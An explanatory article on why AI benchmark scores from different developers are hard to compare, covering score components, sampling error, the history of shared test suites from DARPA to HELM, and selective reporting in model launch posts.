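# Standardised benchmarks and developers' own evaluations: why AI test scores are hard to compare

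## What a benchmark score is and when two scores can be compared

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people can run on many artificial intelligence (AI) models. A score is usually the percentage of tasks the model answered correctly. Developers, the companies and groups that train models, publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. Buyers, researchers and governments use the scores to judge what a model can do and which of several models does it best.

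Suppose one developer reports a score of 80% for its model A, and another reports 76% for its model B, on a test of the same name. A reader can conclude only that each model got its score under conditions its developer chose. To conclude that model A does better on the test, the reader needs to know that both developers used the same tasks, ran them by the same procedure and marked the answers by the same rule. The 4-point gap must also be larger than chance would easily produce.

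Most published AI benchmark scores are produced without an equivalent of a school exam board, which sets one paper, one time limit and one marking scheme for everybody. Benchmarks are still often likened to school exams, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls them standardised tests. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

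### The parts of a score

A score depends on at least six things:

score = f(model, settings, harness, tasks, budget, scoring rule)

GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four options each, shows what they are.

- The model is the exact version under test. For a model that anyone may download, the host matters too: API providers, firms that host models built by others, sometimes serve it in a compressed form or cut its answers short.
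- The settings control how the model generates text. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and reasoning effort sets how long the model works before it answers.
- The harness is the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. Some authors call it a "scaffold". For GPQA Diamond it is little more than a prompt template. For a programming test it may include a code editor, a terminal and a loop that lets the model try again.
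- The tasks are the questions that the evaluator actually ran, which may be fewer than the full set.
- The budget is what the model may spend on a task in tokens (the fragments of words in which it reads and writes), attempts, time or money.
- The scoring rule turns an answer into a mark. Even a multiple-choice test needs a program that finds the chosen letter in the model's text, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that two such programs can mark identical text differently.

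A reader who has only the headline score knows only the names of the model and the benchmark. Before anyone treats the score as a measure of capability, *Inference for Reasoning Models* also asks for the token limit and what happens when the model reaches it, the prompt, the rule for extracting answers, the generation settings, the exact version of the model, the portion of the tasks used, and the uncertainty. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions on Indian financial regulation, describes a leaderboard number as "a property of the measurement protocol as much as of the model".

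Comparability is separate from construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Two models' scores on a poor test of scientific reasoning can be fully comparable and still not show which model is better at scientific reasoning.

### Shared tasks and shared procedure

In a standardised evaluation, the evaluator fixes the tasks, procedure and scoring in advance and keeps them the same for every model. A bespoke evaluation is designed or adapted by a developer for its own models, usually without releasing everything others would need to repeat it. Many published scores fall between the two, because developers use the same questions but little else is the same. When comparing two scores, it helps to check separately whether the tasks match and whether the procedure matches, since all four combinations occur.

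Models get the same test and scoring method when one body runs them all itself. NIST announced a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency will test models from different developers on common data, with common metrics and scoring.

Two evaluations can use the same tasks but different procedures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four public code libraries that contain the GPQA Diamond test. The questions and answer options were identical, but the instructions to the model differed in all four, and the default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other. OpenAI had published two of the four, and their default temperatures differed. These differences seem to do little harm on this simple test, since Epoch AI also found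 that developers' own scores matched independent runs. The same may not be true of other tests, as *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports that variation in the harness alone is enough to produce a ranking of models.

Two scores can also be hard to compare when the test conditions are the same but the questions differ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines one candidate who scores 50% on this year's exam and another who scored 60% on last year's. Even if the exam hall, time limit and marking were identical, last year's paper may have been easier. The same problem arises when a benchmark's maintainers replace its questions but keep its name. Someone then has to run several models on both versions before the old and new scores can be put on one scale.

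When two developers each report a programming test with in-house problems and an in-house harness, their scores share neither. This can also happen when they report the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of them for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties. If another developer ran all 500 with a different harness, the two scores would differ in both problems and harness. The 23 missing problems alone mean that OpenAI's score on all 500 could fall anywhere in a 4.6-point range, which is wider than the gap between models A and B.

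How strictly the procedure must match depends on what the reader wants to compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which includes nine countries and the European Union, advises independent testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to keep the marking the same in every case, including the rubric and the grader. The guidance is less strict about how the model produces its answers. A prompt that suits model A may suit model B badly, and a low score for model B then shows little about what it could have done. Testers who want to measure the best performance a model is capable of therefore adapt the prompt and settings to it. This is called elicitation, and it is the main technical argument for fitting tests to the model.

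A comparison can be fair even when adaptation is allowed, provided that the same rules for it apply to each side. According to *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), what should stay the same depends on what is being compared. If the claim concerns two models, everything except the model should stay the same. If it concerns two complete products, each consisting of a model and its own harness, each side may use its own harness, but the outside conditions should match. In a controlled comparison, the evaluator therefore keeps the tasks, scoring, budget and rules for harnesses fixed. A result for two products does not show how the models inside them compare.

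### Sampling error

Suppose the two developers matched everything and used GPQA Diamond. The 4-point gap may still be due to chance. The test's 198 questions are a small part of all the questions its writers could have set, and each model would have scored a little higher or lower on another 198 of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the ordinary statistics of experiments to this problem, and the rest of this section follows his method except where another author is named.

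Where each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a score of 80% on 198 questions, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. For a score of 76%, it is 3.0 points.

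The difference between two independent scores is less certain than either score, because it combines the errors of both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, √(2.84² + 3.04²) = 4.2 points. By the usual 95% test, a difference is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. Two independently reported scores at this level on GPQA Diamond must therefore differ by about 8 points to be significant, and models A and B differ by half that.

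A single model's scores can vary by the same amount. Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of the same implementation varied about as much.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. For a gap between 80% and 76% to be statistically significant, each developer would need about 820 questions. MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 14,042, which brings the standard error at 80% down to 0.3 points. Even with that many questions, the order of models with close scores can be uncertain. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-analysed a table of nine models with MMLU scores between 69.4% and 89.9%. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, those of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Each would have been significant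 if it had been the only comparison. But nine models form 36 pairs, and some will appear to differ significantly by chance, so Chandrahas used a stricter threshold.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, a model that misreads a passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller measured this effect with Anthropic's models on one such test, DROP. The simple method gave a standard error of 0.44, which rose to 1.34 when he grouped the questions by passage. The formula also omits other sources of variation, such as the choice of prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

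Elicitation reduces the number of questions available for the final score. A tester who adjusts prompts on the same questions that produce that score will overstate the model's ability, so NAAIMES recommends separate sets of questions for adjustment and for the final result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions for the final result. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions and a standard error of between 5 and 6 points at a score of 80%, so a tester can hardly elicit carefully and measure precisely on a benchmark of this size.

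### Question-by-question results

The 8-point threshold is calculated as if the two scores came from separate samples of questions. If both models answered the same 198 questions, much of the luck is shared, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. A paired comparison takes this into account by comparing the models' results on each question. The results for models A and B might look as follows.

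| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 144 | 14 |
| Model A wrong | 6 | 34 |

Model A has 158 correct answers (80%) and model B has 150 (76%). On 178 questions they did equally well or equally badly, and those questions contribute nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the 14 that only model A solved and the 6 that only model B solved. The difference is 8/198, or 4.0 points, and its standard error is

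√(14 + 6 − (14 − 6)²/198)/198 = 0.022

That is 2.2 points, against 4.2 in the unpaired calculation. The lead is now 1.8 standard errors instead of about 1, which is still below 1.96. An exact test on the 20 disputed questions is less favourable to model A. If each model were equally likely to win each of those questions, a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. Had the models disagreed on only 12 questions, split 10 to 2, the same 4-point lead would have passed either test. The models' percentage scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each question to tell the cases apart.

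Developers often do not publish those results. Chandrahas had only the overall percentages for the nine MMLU models, so he could not run a paired test, which might have confirmed some of the gaps he left open. Wang, a researcher at Meta, offers a rough substitute. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, he found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. If both models answered the same questions under the same procedure, the standard error on GPQA Diamond would be about 2.8 points and the threshold between 5 and 6, so the 4-point lead would still fall short.

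### Repeated trials

A language model may answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, since its text generation involves chance. A score from one pass through the test thus contains two kinds of noise: one from the selection of questions, the other from the particular run. Miller separates them:

variance of the score = (question variance + run variance/K)/n

K is the number of times the model answers each question. Averaging over more runs shrinks the run variance towards zero, but only a larger n can reduce the question variance. In his example, answers are marked right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. Counting ten answers to each of 198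 questions as 1,980 separate questions would make the result look far more precise than it is.

Miller calculates how large the true difference between two models must be for a paired comparison on a 198-question test to detect it 80% of the time. He gets 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. However, he mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, when his own assumptions imply 1/12. Correcting this lowers the figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even with unlimited answers per question, the smallest detectable difference would be 5.7 points.

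Whether repeating runs is worthwhile depends on whether the noise from runs or the noise from questions is larger. When Wang compared models in pairs at ordinary temperatures, the noise from runs was usually larger. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to pass the 95% test in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. His data come only from tests with correct answers, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of evaluation.

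Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, even though it seems to remove run-to-run noise with less computation. At zero, the model gives its most likely answer every time, so a question it got right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right. This makes the runs more alike but increases the variance between questions, which triples in one of his examples. The test also no longer measures the model at the temperature people use.

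The noise from questions disappears only when a claim concerns those particular questions and no others. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. With enough repeated runs, the developer of model A could show beyond reasonable doubt that its model does better on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. To claim that the model is better at graduate-level science questions in general, the developer would have to account for the noise from questions, and 198 questions may be too few.

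## How shared benchmark suites developed

Researchers were testing rival systems on the same data long before language models existed. In 1959 Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles in a doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition, and according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) he mailed his data set to other researchers. *More than Marketing?* (2024) recounts that benchmarking itself began with computer hardware, when buyers had to choose from a growing range of machines. Public agencies valued standard tests because they had to compare vendors fairly, while private firms put profit first and could settle for cheaper, less rigorous tests.

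### The common task method

By the 1980s an influential critic had accused speech and language researchers of being charmed by theory and neglecting performance. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits the response to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded much of the AI research in the United States. They developed what became known as the Common Task Framework.

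Every team in a competition received the same task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and the same data for building its system. The organisers kept a separate test set hidden, so no team could fit its system to the answers. A neutral body then scored all the systems in the same way. For speech, this body was NIST, which was organising competitions with DARPA by the late 1980s.

Shared benchmarks let researchers test an idea without waiting for an occasional evaluation. They could make a change, measure the result and keep the change if the score rose, a practice called hill climbing. The field also became easier to enter, because newcomers had a defined goal and the data to pursue it.

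According to Quanta Magazine, the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, and this result helped bring on a long decline in funding. A team that disliked its result could not switch to a more favourable metric or withhold its score.

Over the following decade, DARPA's tasks moved from spoken requests for air travel information to news broadcasts and then to spontaneous conversation, with its hesitations and half-finished words, according to *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010). NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) did similar work for search and later expanded to cover several languages, speech and video. *Academic competitions* (2023) credits TREC with speeding up the development of search engines.

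ImageNet brought large-scale shared competition to computer vision. Its organisers ran a yearly contest in classifying photographs and withheld the answers for the test images. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin and set off the rise of deep learning, the approach behind today's language models. *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (2018) called ImageNet a "ubiquitous standard" for recognising objects. Other researchers later repeated the test on new photographs to check how much of the progress was real.

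### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Most language systems of the 2010s worked on a single task, and their developers rebuilt or retrained them for the next. A high score on one data set showed little about how a system would handle another. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined nine existing English tasks into one suite. They included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. A system's overall score was its average over all nine.

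GLUE kept much of the common task method. Entrants ran their own systems on the test questions and chose when to upload the outputs to a website, which marked them. For four of the nine data sets, nobody had ever published the test answers.

The best average score on GLUE rose very quickly, from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured a human average of 87.1. By early July, about 15 months after GLUE appeared, a model had reached 88.4. The people tested were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and Nangia and Bowman described their estimate as conservative. GLUE also included a separate diagnostic set of hand-picked sentence pairs, which did not count towards the average. On that set, the best models scored only 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people.

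In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built a harder replacement for GLUE. They asked other researchers to propose tasks, received about 30 proposals, and tried the suitable ones on people and a model based on Google's BERT. They dropped tasks that people could not do without long training and tasks the model already did well. Eight tasks remained, including the two hardest from GLUE.

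On 29 December 2020, about 19 months after SuperGLUE was released, Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human average on it, scoring 89.9 against 89.8. The results for each task, taken from *DeBERTa* (2020), are more mixed than the averages suggest. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their average.

| Task | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 89.0 | 90.4 |
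| CB (whether a writer is committed to a claim) | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| MultiRC (questions with several right answers) | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news stories) | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC (word meanings in context) | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | 89.8 | 89.9 |

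DeBERTa did better than people on three tasks and worse on five. Without MultiRC, people would have led by 93.1 to 91.9. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that the average did not show AI ahead on every task. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) rescaled each task so that human performance equalled 1, included the diagnostic sets and took the geometric mean. DeBERTa scored 0.987, just below people.

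The human figures were uncertain. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the RTE figure came from the majority vote of five paid workers on a sample of 100 test questions. A 0.1-point gap between a model and such a baseline is too small to support a claim that machines had overtaken people.

### MMLU and the loss of the hidden test

SuperGLUE's tasks had to be solvable by most college-educated English speakers, and its designers excluded specialist material such as medical notes. By 2020, models had trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but existing benchmarks tested little of what they might have learned there. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test that included specialist subjects. It covered 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to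 professional law and medicine.

Students gathered MMLU's 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Guessing would score 25%. People without specialist training scored 34.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, which happens to match SuperGLUE's human average. They based the estimate on the 95th-percentile scores of people who took the real exams, and made an educated guess where those scores were unavailable.

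MMLU also changed how models are tested. GLUE and SuperGLUE supplied training data for each task, and entrants normally fine-tuned their models on it. In MMLU, models are tested without training on the task, with at most five worked examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. Developers could therefore run the whole test on one general-purpose model without fine-tuning it.

Hendrycks and colleagues released the MMLU test and its code, so no one had to submit anything to a server. This made the test easy to adopt. It also put the questions and answers on the internet, where developers collect training data, and whoever ran the test had to mark it themselves.

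Developers were soon running MMLU on their own models. In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported 60% for DeepMind's Gopher and compared it with the 43.9% that the MMLU paper gave for GPT-3. Three months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, which was above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Such comparisons between models combined results from a developer's own test run with results from someone else's, a practice the GLUE server had made unnecessary.

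### BIG-bench and the problem of short-lived tests

GLUE and SuperGLUE had each lasted less than two years. The founders of BIG-bench called this pattern "challenge-solve-and-replace", according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and tried to escape it by letting anyone propose tasks, which reviewers judged against ten criteria. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions, on subjects from linguistics and physics to film recommendations. The best models of 2022 averaged less than 20 on a scale where experts would score close to 100.

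The full suite was large and its tasks needed different kinds of marking. Researchers came to favour a subset called BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the subset's creators removed tasks that had too many subtasks, too few examples or no human baseline, and tasks that a simple program could not mark. They also removed every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater. The 23 remaining tasks were therefore ones on which models were known to do badly.

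The subset was made up of tasks that models had failed, so scores had room to rise, but GPT-4 soon matched or beat the human result on 17 of the 23 tasks. A harder successor, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, followed in 2025, the second round of replacement in a project that had set out to end the cycle. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* attributes the earlier subset's popularity to its difficulty, simple marking and wide range of reasoning skills.

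### EleutherAI's harness

Once anyone could run a test themselves, each team wrote or adapted its own code, which introduced small differences between versions. The non-profit research group EleutherAI addressed this with a shared library, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which was in use by 2021. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the library's purpose as running any benchmark on any model. The library contains an implementation of each test with default settings, so others can repeat a run if the researcher reports the task and the library version.

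The maintainers' default is the procedure that developers of large models agree on. If the developers disagree, the maintainers use a clear official implementation or, if there isn't one, the common practice among evaluators. As a last resort, they choose the version they prefer among those in use.

Biderman and colleagues give practical reasons for favouring developers' testing methods over evaluators'. Developers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and many do not let outsiders run the models described in their papers. An outsider who wants a comparable score must then copy the developer's method. As a result, the library, which was meant to standardise testing, took many of its standards from the companies whose models it tested.

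The library solved a different problem from the one DARPA and NIST had addressed. It gave people the same code, but did not determine which tests to use, who should run them or whether the answers were hidden.

### HELM

A team at Stanford University went further and ran the models itself for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). The team first checked which tests had already been run on which models. The average model had results on 17.9% of the 16 scenarios the team considered central, or about three. This count was generous, since it included any result by anyone under any conditions. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no data sets in common. Several models had no public results.

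The team then tested 30 models from 12 organisations and raised the figure to 96%, which meant that the average model was tested on more than 15 of the 16 scenarios. Technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests. The work took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, and used more than 12 billion tokens. Fees for the commercial models came to $38,001, and the open models used about 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processors.

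HELM's developers first listed what a language model might need to do and what users might want from it, then looked for tests to match, whereas earlier suites had been built from existing data sets. A scenario in HELM combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about books in English. This approach made it possible to see what was missing, and the paper lists these gaps, the largest being that HELM covered only English.

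HELM measured each core scenario in up to seven ways:

- accuracy;
- calibration, which is whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- robustness, which is how well accuracy holds up when the text contains typing errors and similar changes;
- fairness, which includes how well it holds up when the dialect changes;
- bias;
- toxicity;
- efficiency.

HELM covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations of 16 scenarios and 7 metrics. It also included 26 other scenarios to test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text.

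The extra metrics sometimes revealed weaknesses that accuracy alone did not show. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, a model by Microsoft and Nvidia was the third most accurate, at 72.6%. When the testers altered the text slightly, its score fell to 38.9%.

#### The cost of one prompt for all

Liang and colleagues gave every model the same simple prompts with five worked examples. They wanted to encourage developers to build models that respond to ordinary instructions, without wording tailored to each model. They acknowledged that more elaborate prompts would have raised the scores and might have changed the findings.

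Their own experiments show how much can depend on this choice. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% when each option came in a separate prompt with no worked examples, which made it one of the most accurate models. With all the options in one prompt and five examples, it scored 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because the number of examples also changed, the drop can't be attributed to the layout alone.

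The best format differed from model to model, so the testers could not adopt a single format that suited every model best. Liang and colleagues called this a fundamental challenge for fair standardisation. Elicitation is meant to solve this problem.

HELM restored the neutral scorer but not the hidden test set. It used mostly public data, and the HELM team admitted that they knew little about how far models had already trained on it. They published every prompt and model response, so other researchers could check the marking. They could test only the models they had access to, which excluded Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, two models they expected to be highly accurate.

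#### HELM after 2022

HELM continued to grow for a time. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) used results for 37 models from one later version, and the next version added seven more. HELM ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the core scenarios. Adding a model can therefore change the others' win rates, even if their answers stay the same.

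Running all 42 HELM scenarios was expensive, so a smaller edition, HELM-lite, cut them to ten. It still relied on public questions, which models can be trained on. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrated this danger with "cheating" models deliberately trained on the test sets of all ten scenarios.

HELM's software is still in use. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* names it as one of three widely used harnesses, alongside EleutherAI's library and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. The project it describes repeated tasks from the HELM leaderboard. Most results matched the official ones, and the team traced the exceptions to faults in procedure. This is good evidence that scores are repeatable when the procedure and outputs are published.

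### The Open LLM Leaderboard

HELM tested a few dozen well-known models. By 2023 developers were publishing far greater numbers of open models, which anyone may download. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of them, began testing them on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard used a fixed set of benchmarks and EleutherAI's harness, and evaluated more than 11,000 models in about two years.

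The leaderboard served as a neutral scorer for open models, on a far larger scale than any earlier suite. However, its tests and code were public. In 2023, a dispute over why its MMLU scores differed from published ones drew attention to how the code affected scores. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers trained their models to match the leaderboard's answer format, down to the characters that separated parts of the prompt.

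Rising scores were also a problem, and in June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks with six others, including GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and a harder version of MMLU. *Challenging Human-Level Models* describes the new set as more difficult and harder to game.

The new tests introduced their own marking errors. According to the newsletter article *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its program had rejected correct mathematical answers written in an unexpected format. The average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. When a central scorer makes a mistake, it applies to every model, but some lose more points than others. Having one scorer did allow all the results to be corrected together.

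The leaderboard closed the following month. In a post on Hugging Face's site, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and pointed readers to leaderboards that other groups maintained, starting with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the Open LLM Leaderboard among its archived projects.

Hugging Face has since introduced Community Evals. Dominguez writes in *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* that each benchmark can host its own leaderboard, which automatically collects results from the pages where developers publish their models. A score's appearance on a leaderboard does not mean that Hugging Face ran the test.

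### From papers to launch posts

The Open LLM Leaderboard never covered the most capable commercial models, because their developers do not release them for download. The main public comparisons of those models had moved to company announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, find that press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers establish how their models compare. For a launch post, the developer runs the tests, selects the results and writes the account of them, without needing a reviewer's approval.

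Commercial pressure explains part of the change, since good scores help developers attract customers and justify very large investments. Some developers also described powerful models that they never released, so outsiders could not test them and the only scores were the developers' own. When Meta introduced its first Llama model, it had to copy figures for PaLM and Chinchilla from their developers' reports because it could not run either model.

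Access through a paid interface only partly solves this. Many such interfaces do not reveal the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which some standard tests require. The fees are also hardest on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the field has let developers "grade their own homework".

Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Baack and colleagues identified who created the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their 2025 launches. Of the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Government employees made up 0.4% of all authors, although the field's testing methods began with government programmes. Industry authors may not work for the company whose model is being tested, so these figures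 do not show how often developers use their own tests.

### Who runs shared tests in late 2026

Developers still produce the scores that most people see first. Independent organisations such as Epoch AI then rerun some of the same benchmarks, and the company Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests in an index. The index had reached its fifth version by the end of October 2026, when Lambert (2026) reviewed independent testing in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*. In his view, developers know how to raise a score if they can pay for it, but there is no comparable method for creating a meaningful test of the most advanced models.

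These testers have no common procedure. IBM Research counts more than two dozen harnesses in use, and each tester decides which models and benchmarks to include. They also cannot require developers to take part, whereas DARPA could require it of the researchers it funded.

The programme that NIST announced in July 2026 most closely resembles the early trials. If it goes ahead as described, a neutral body will again score the tests, but developers could still see the questions beforehand unless NIST withholds them.

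## Which tests developers choose to report

Developers decide which scores to show when they announce a model, and their choices overlap little. Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark highlighted in the main announcements of 139 AI models released in 2025. The models came from 11 developers in the United States, Europe and China, chosen using Chatbot Arena rankings and Stanford's AI Index. Developers highlighted at least one benchmark for 112 of the models, and 231 different benchmarks in total.

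Of these 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most highlighted benchmark was AIME 2025, problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. Two announcements picked at random would therefore both include it only about 22% of the time (0.468²). The chance is 6% for MMMLU, a translation of MMLU and the tenth most highlighted benchmark.

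Preferences also differ by region. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. MMMU, which combines text with images, ranked second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones. Developers' choices overlap more within broad categories, since 74.5% of announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. But one developer's score on GPQA Diamond can't be compared directly with another's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

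New models are hard to compare with old ones for a similar reason. Of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025, 28.1% were published that year and 31.6% the year before, so a developer that announced a model in 2023 could not have reported most of them.

Baack and colleagues also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI, the most notable case, accounted for ten of these, and just over half of the 36 dated from 2025. Developers' own tests explain only a small part of the fragmentation. Even if all 36 were among the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used, outsiders would have made the other 110. Most of the fragmentation therefore arises because developers choose different tests from among those that outsiders have made.

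The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether announcements used to overlap more. It also leaves out system cards, the documents in which developers report capability and safety tests at release. Two developers whose launch posts share no benchmarks may still have published scores on the same benchmark in their system cards. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found some overlap in later release reports. It collected the benchmarks from the main results tables for five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and kept those that at least two reports cited.

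### How selection can create a lead

Suppose a developer compares its model with another on 20 tests, and the two are equally able on every test. The measured difference on each test has a standard error of 3 points, roughly what a paired comparison on GPQA Diamond gives. The developer's model will come out ahead on about ten tests by luck and behind on the rest.

The developer then publishes the five tests on which its model did best. With 20 random differences of this size, the largest lead will be 5.6 points on average, and the next four will be 4.2, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.2 points. The announcement will therefore show an average lead of

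(5.6 + 4.2 + 3.4 + 2.8 + 2.2)/5 = 3.6 points

A reader who did not know about the other 15 tests would find this lead convincing. If the five tests had been chosen in advance, their average would have a standard error of 3/√5 = 1.3 points, and a 3.6-point lead would be 2.7 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The rival developer could publish its own best five from the same 20 tests and show an average lead of 3.6 points in the other direction, even though every score in both announcements was correct.

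The false lead grows with the number of tests the developer ran. If the developer ran only five and published them all, the expected lead would be zero. The best five of ten tests would show an average lead of 2.2 points, and the best five of 40 would show 4.8. To judge published results, a reader therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran, or which ones it committed to reporting before it saw the scores.

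This calculation assumes that the models are equal on every test and that luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another. Real models have strengths and weaknesses, so suppose the true differences also vary from test to test, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured differences then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the best five show an average lead of 6.1 points. An independent tester who repeated those five tests would still find a lead of about 3.9 points, the part that reflects true differences. Rerunning a developer's chosen tests can therefore confirm the scores without correcting the impression that its model is better overall.

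It is harder to establish how often developers select results in this way. *GardenBench* (2026) argues that developers can publish their models' strong benchmark results and withhold weaker ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, also lists selective testing or disclosure as a problem. However, launch posts do not list omitted results, and a developer may leave out a test for innocent reasons, such as cost or lack of space.

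*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether leading developers were optimising for the benchmarks they reported or reporting scores strategically. It estimated models' capabilities from nine benchmarks on which those developers had reported scores, then from ten on which they had not. Either practice should have made their models look better on the first set, but the comparison showed no statistically significant evidence of this.

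That result counts against a large, general inflation of scores on popular tests, but it is weaker evidence on whether developers choose tests selectively from one launch to the next. The analysis counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it. If a developer reported AIME for one model and dropped it for the next, AIME would have counted as reported for both.

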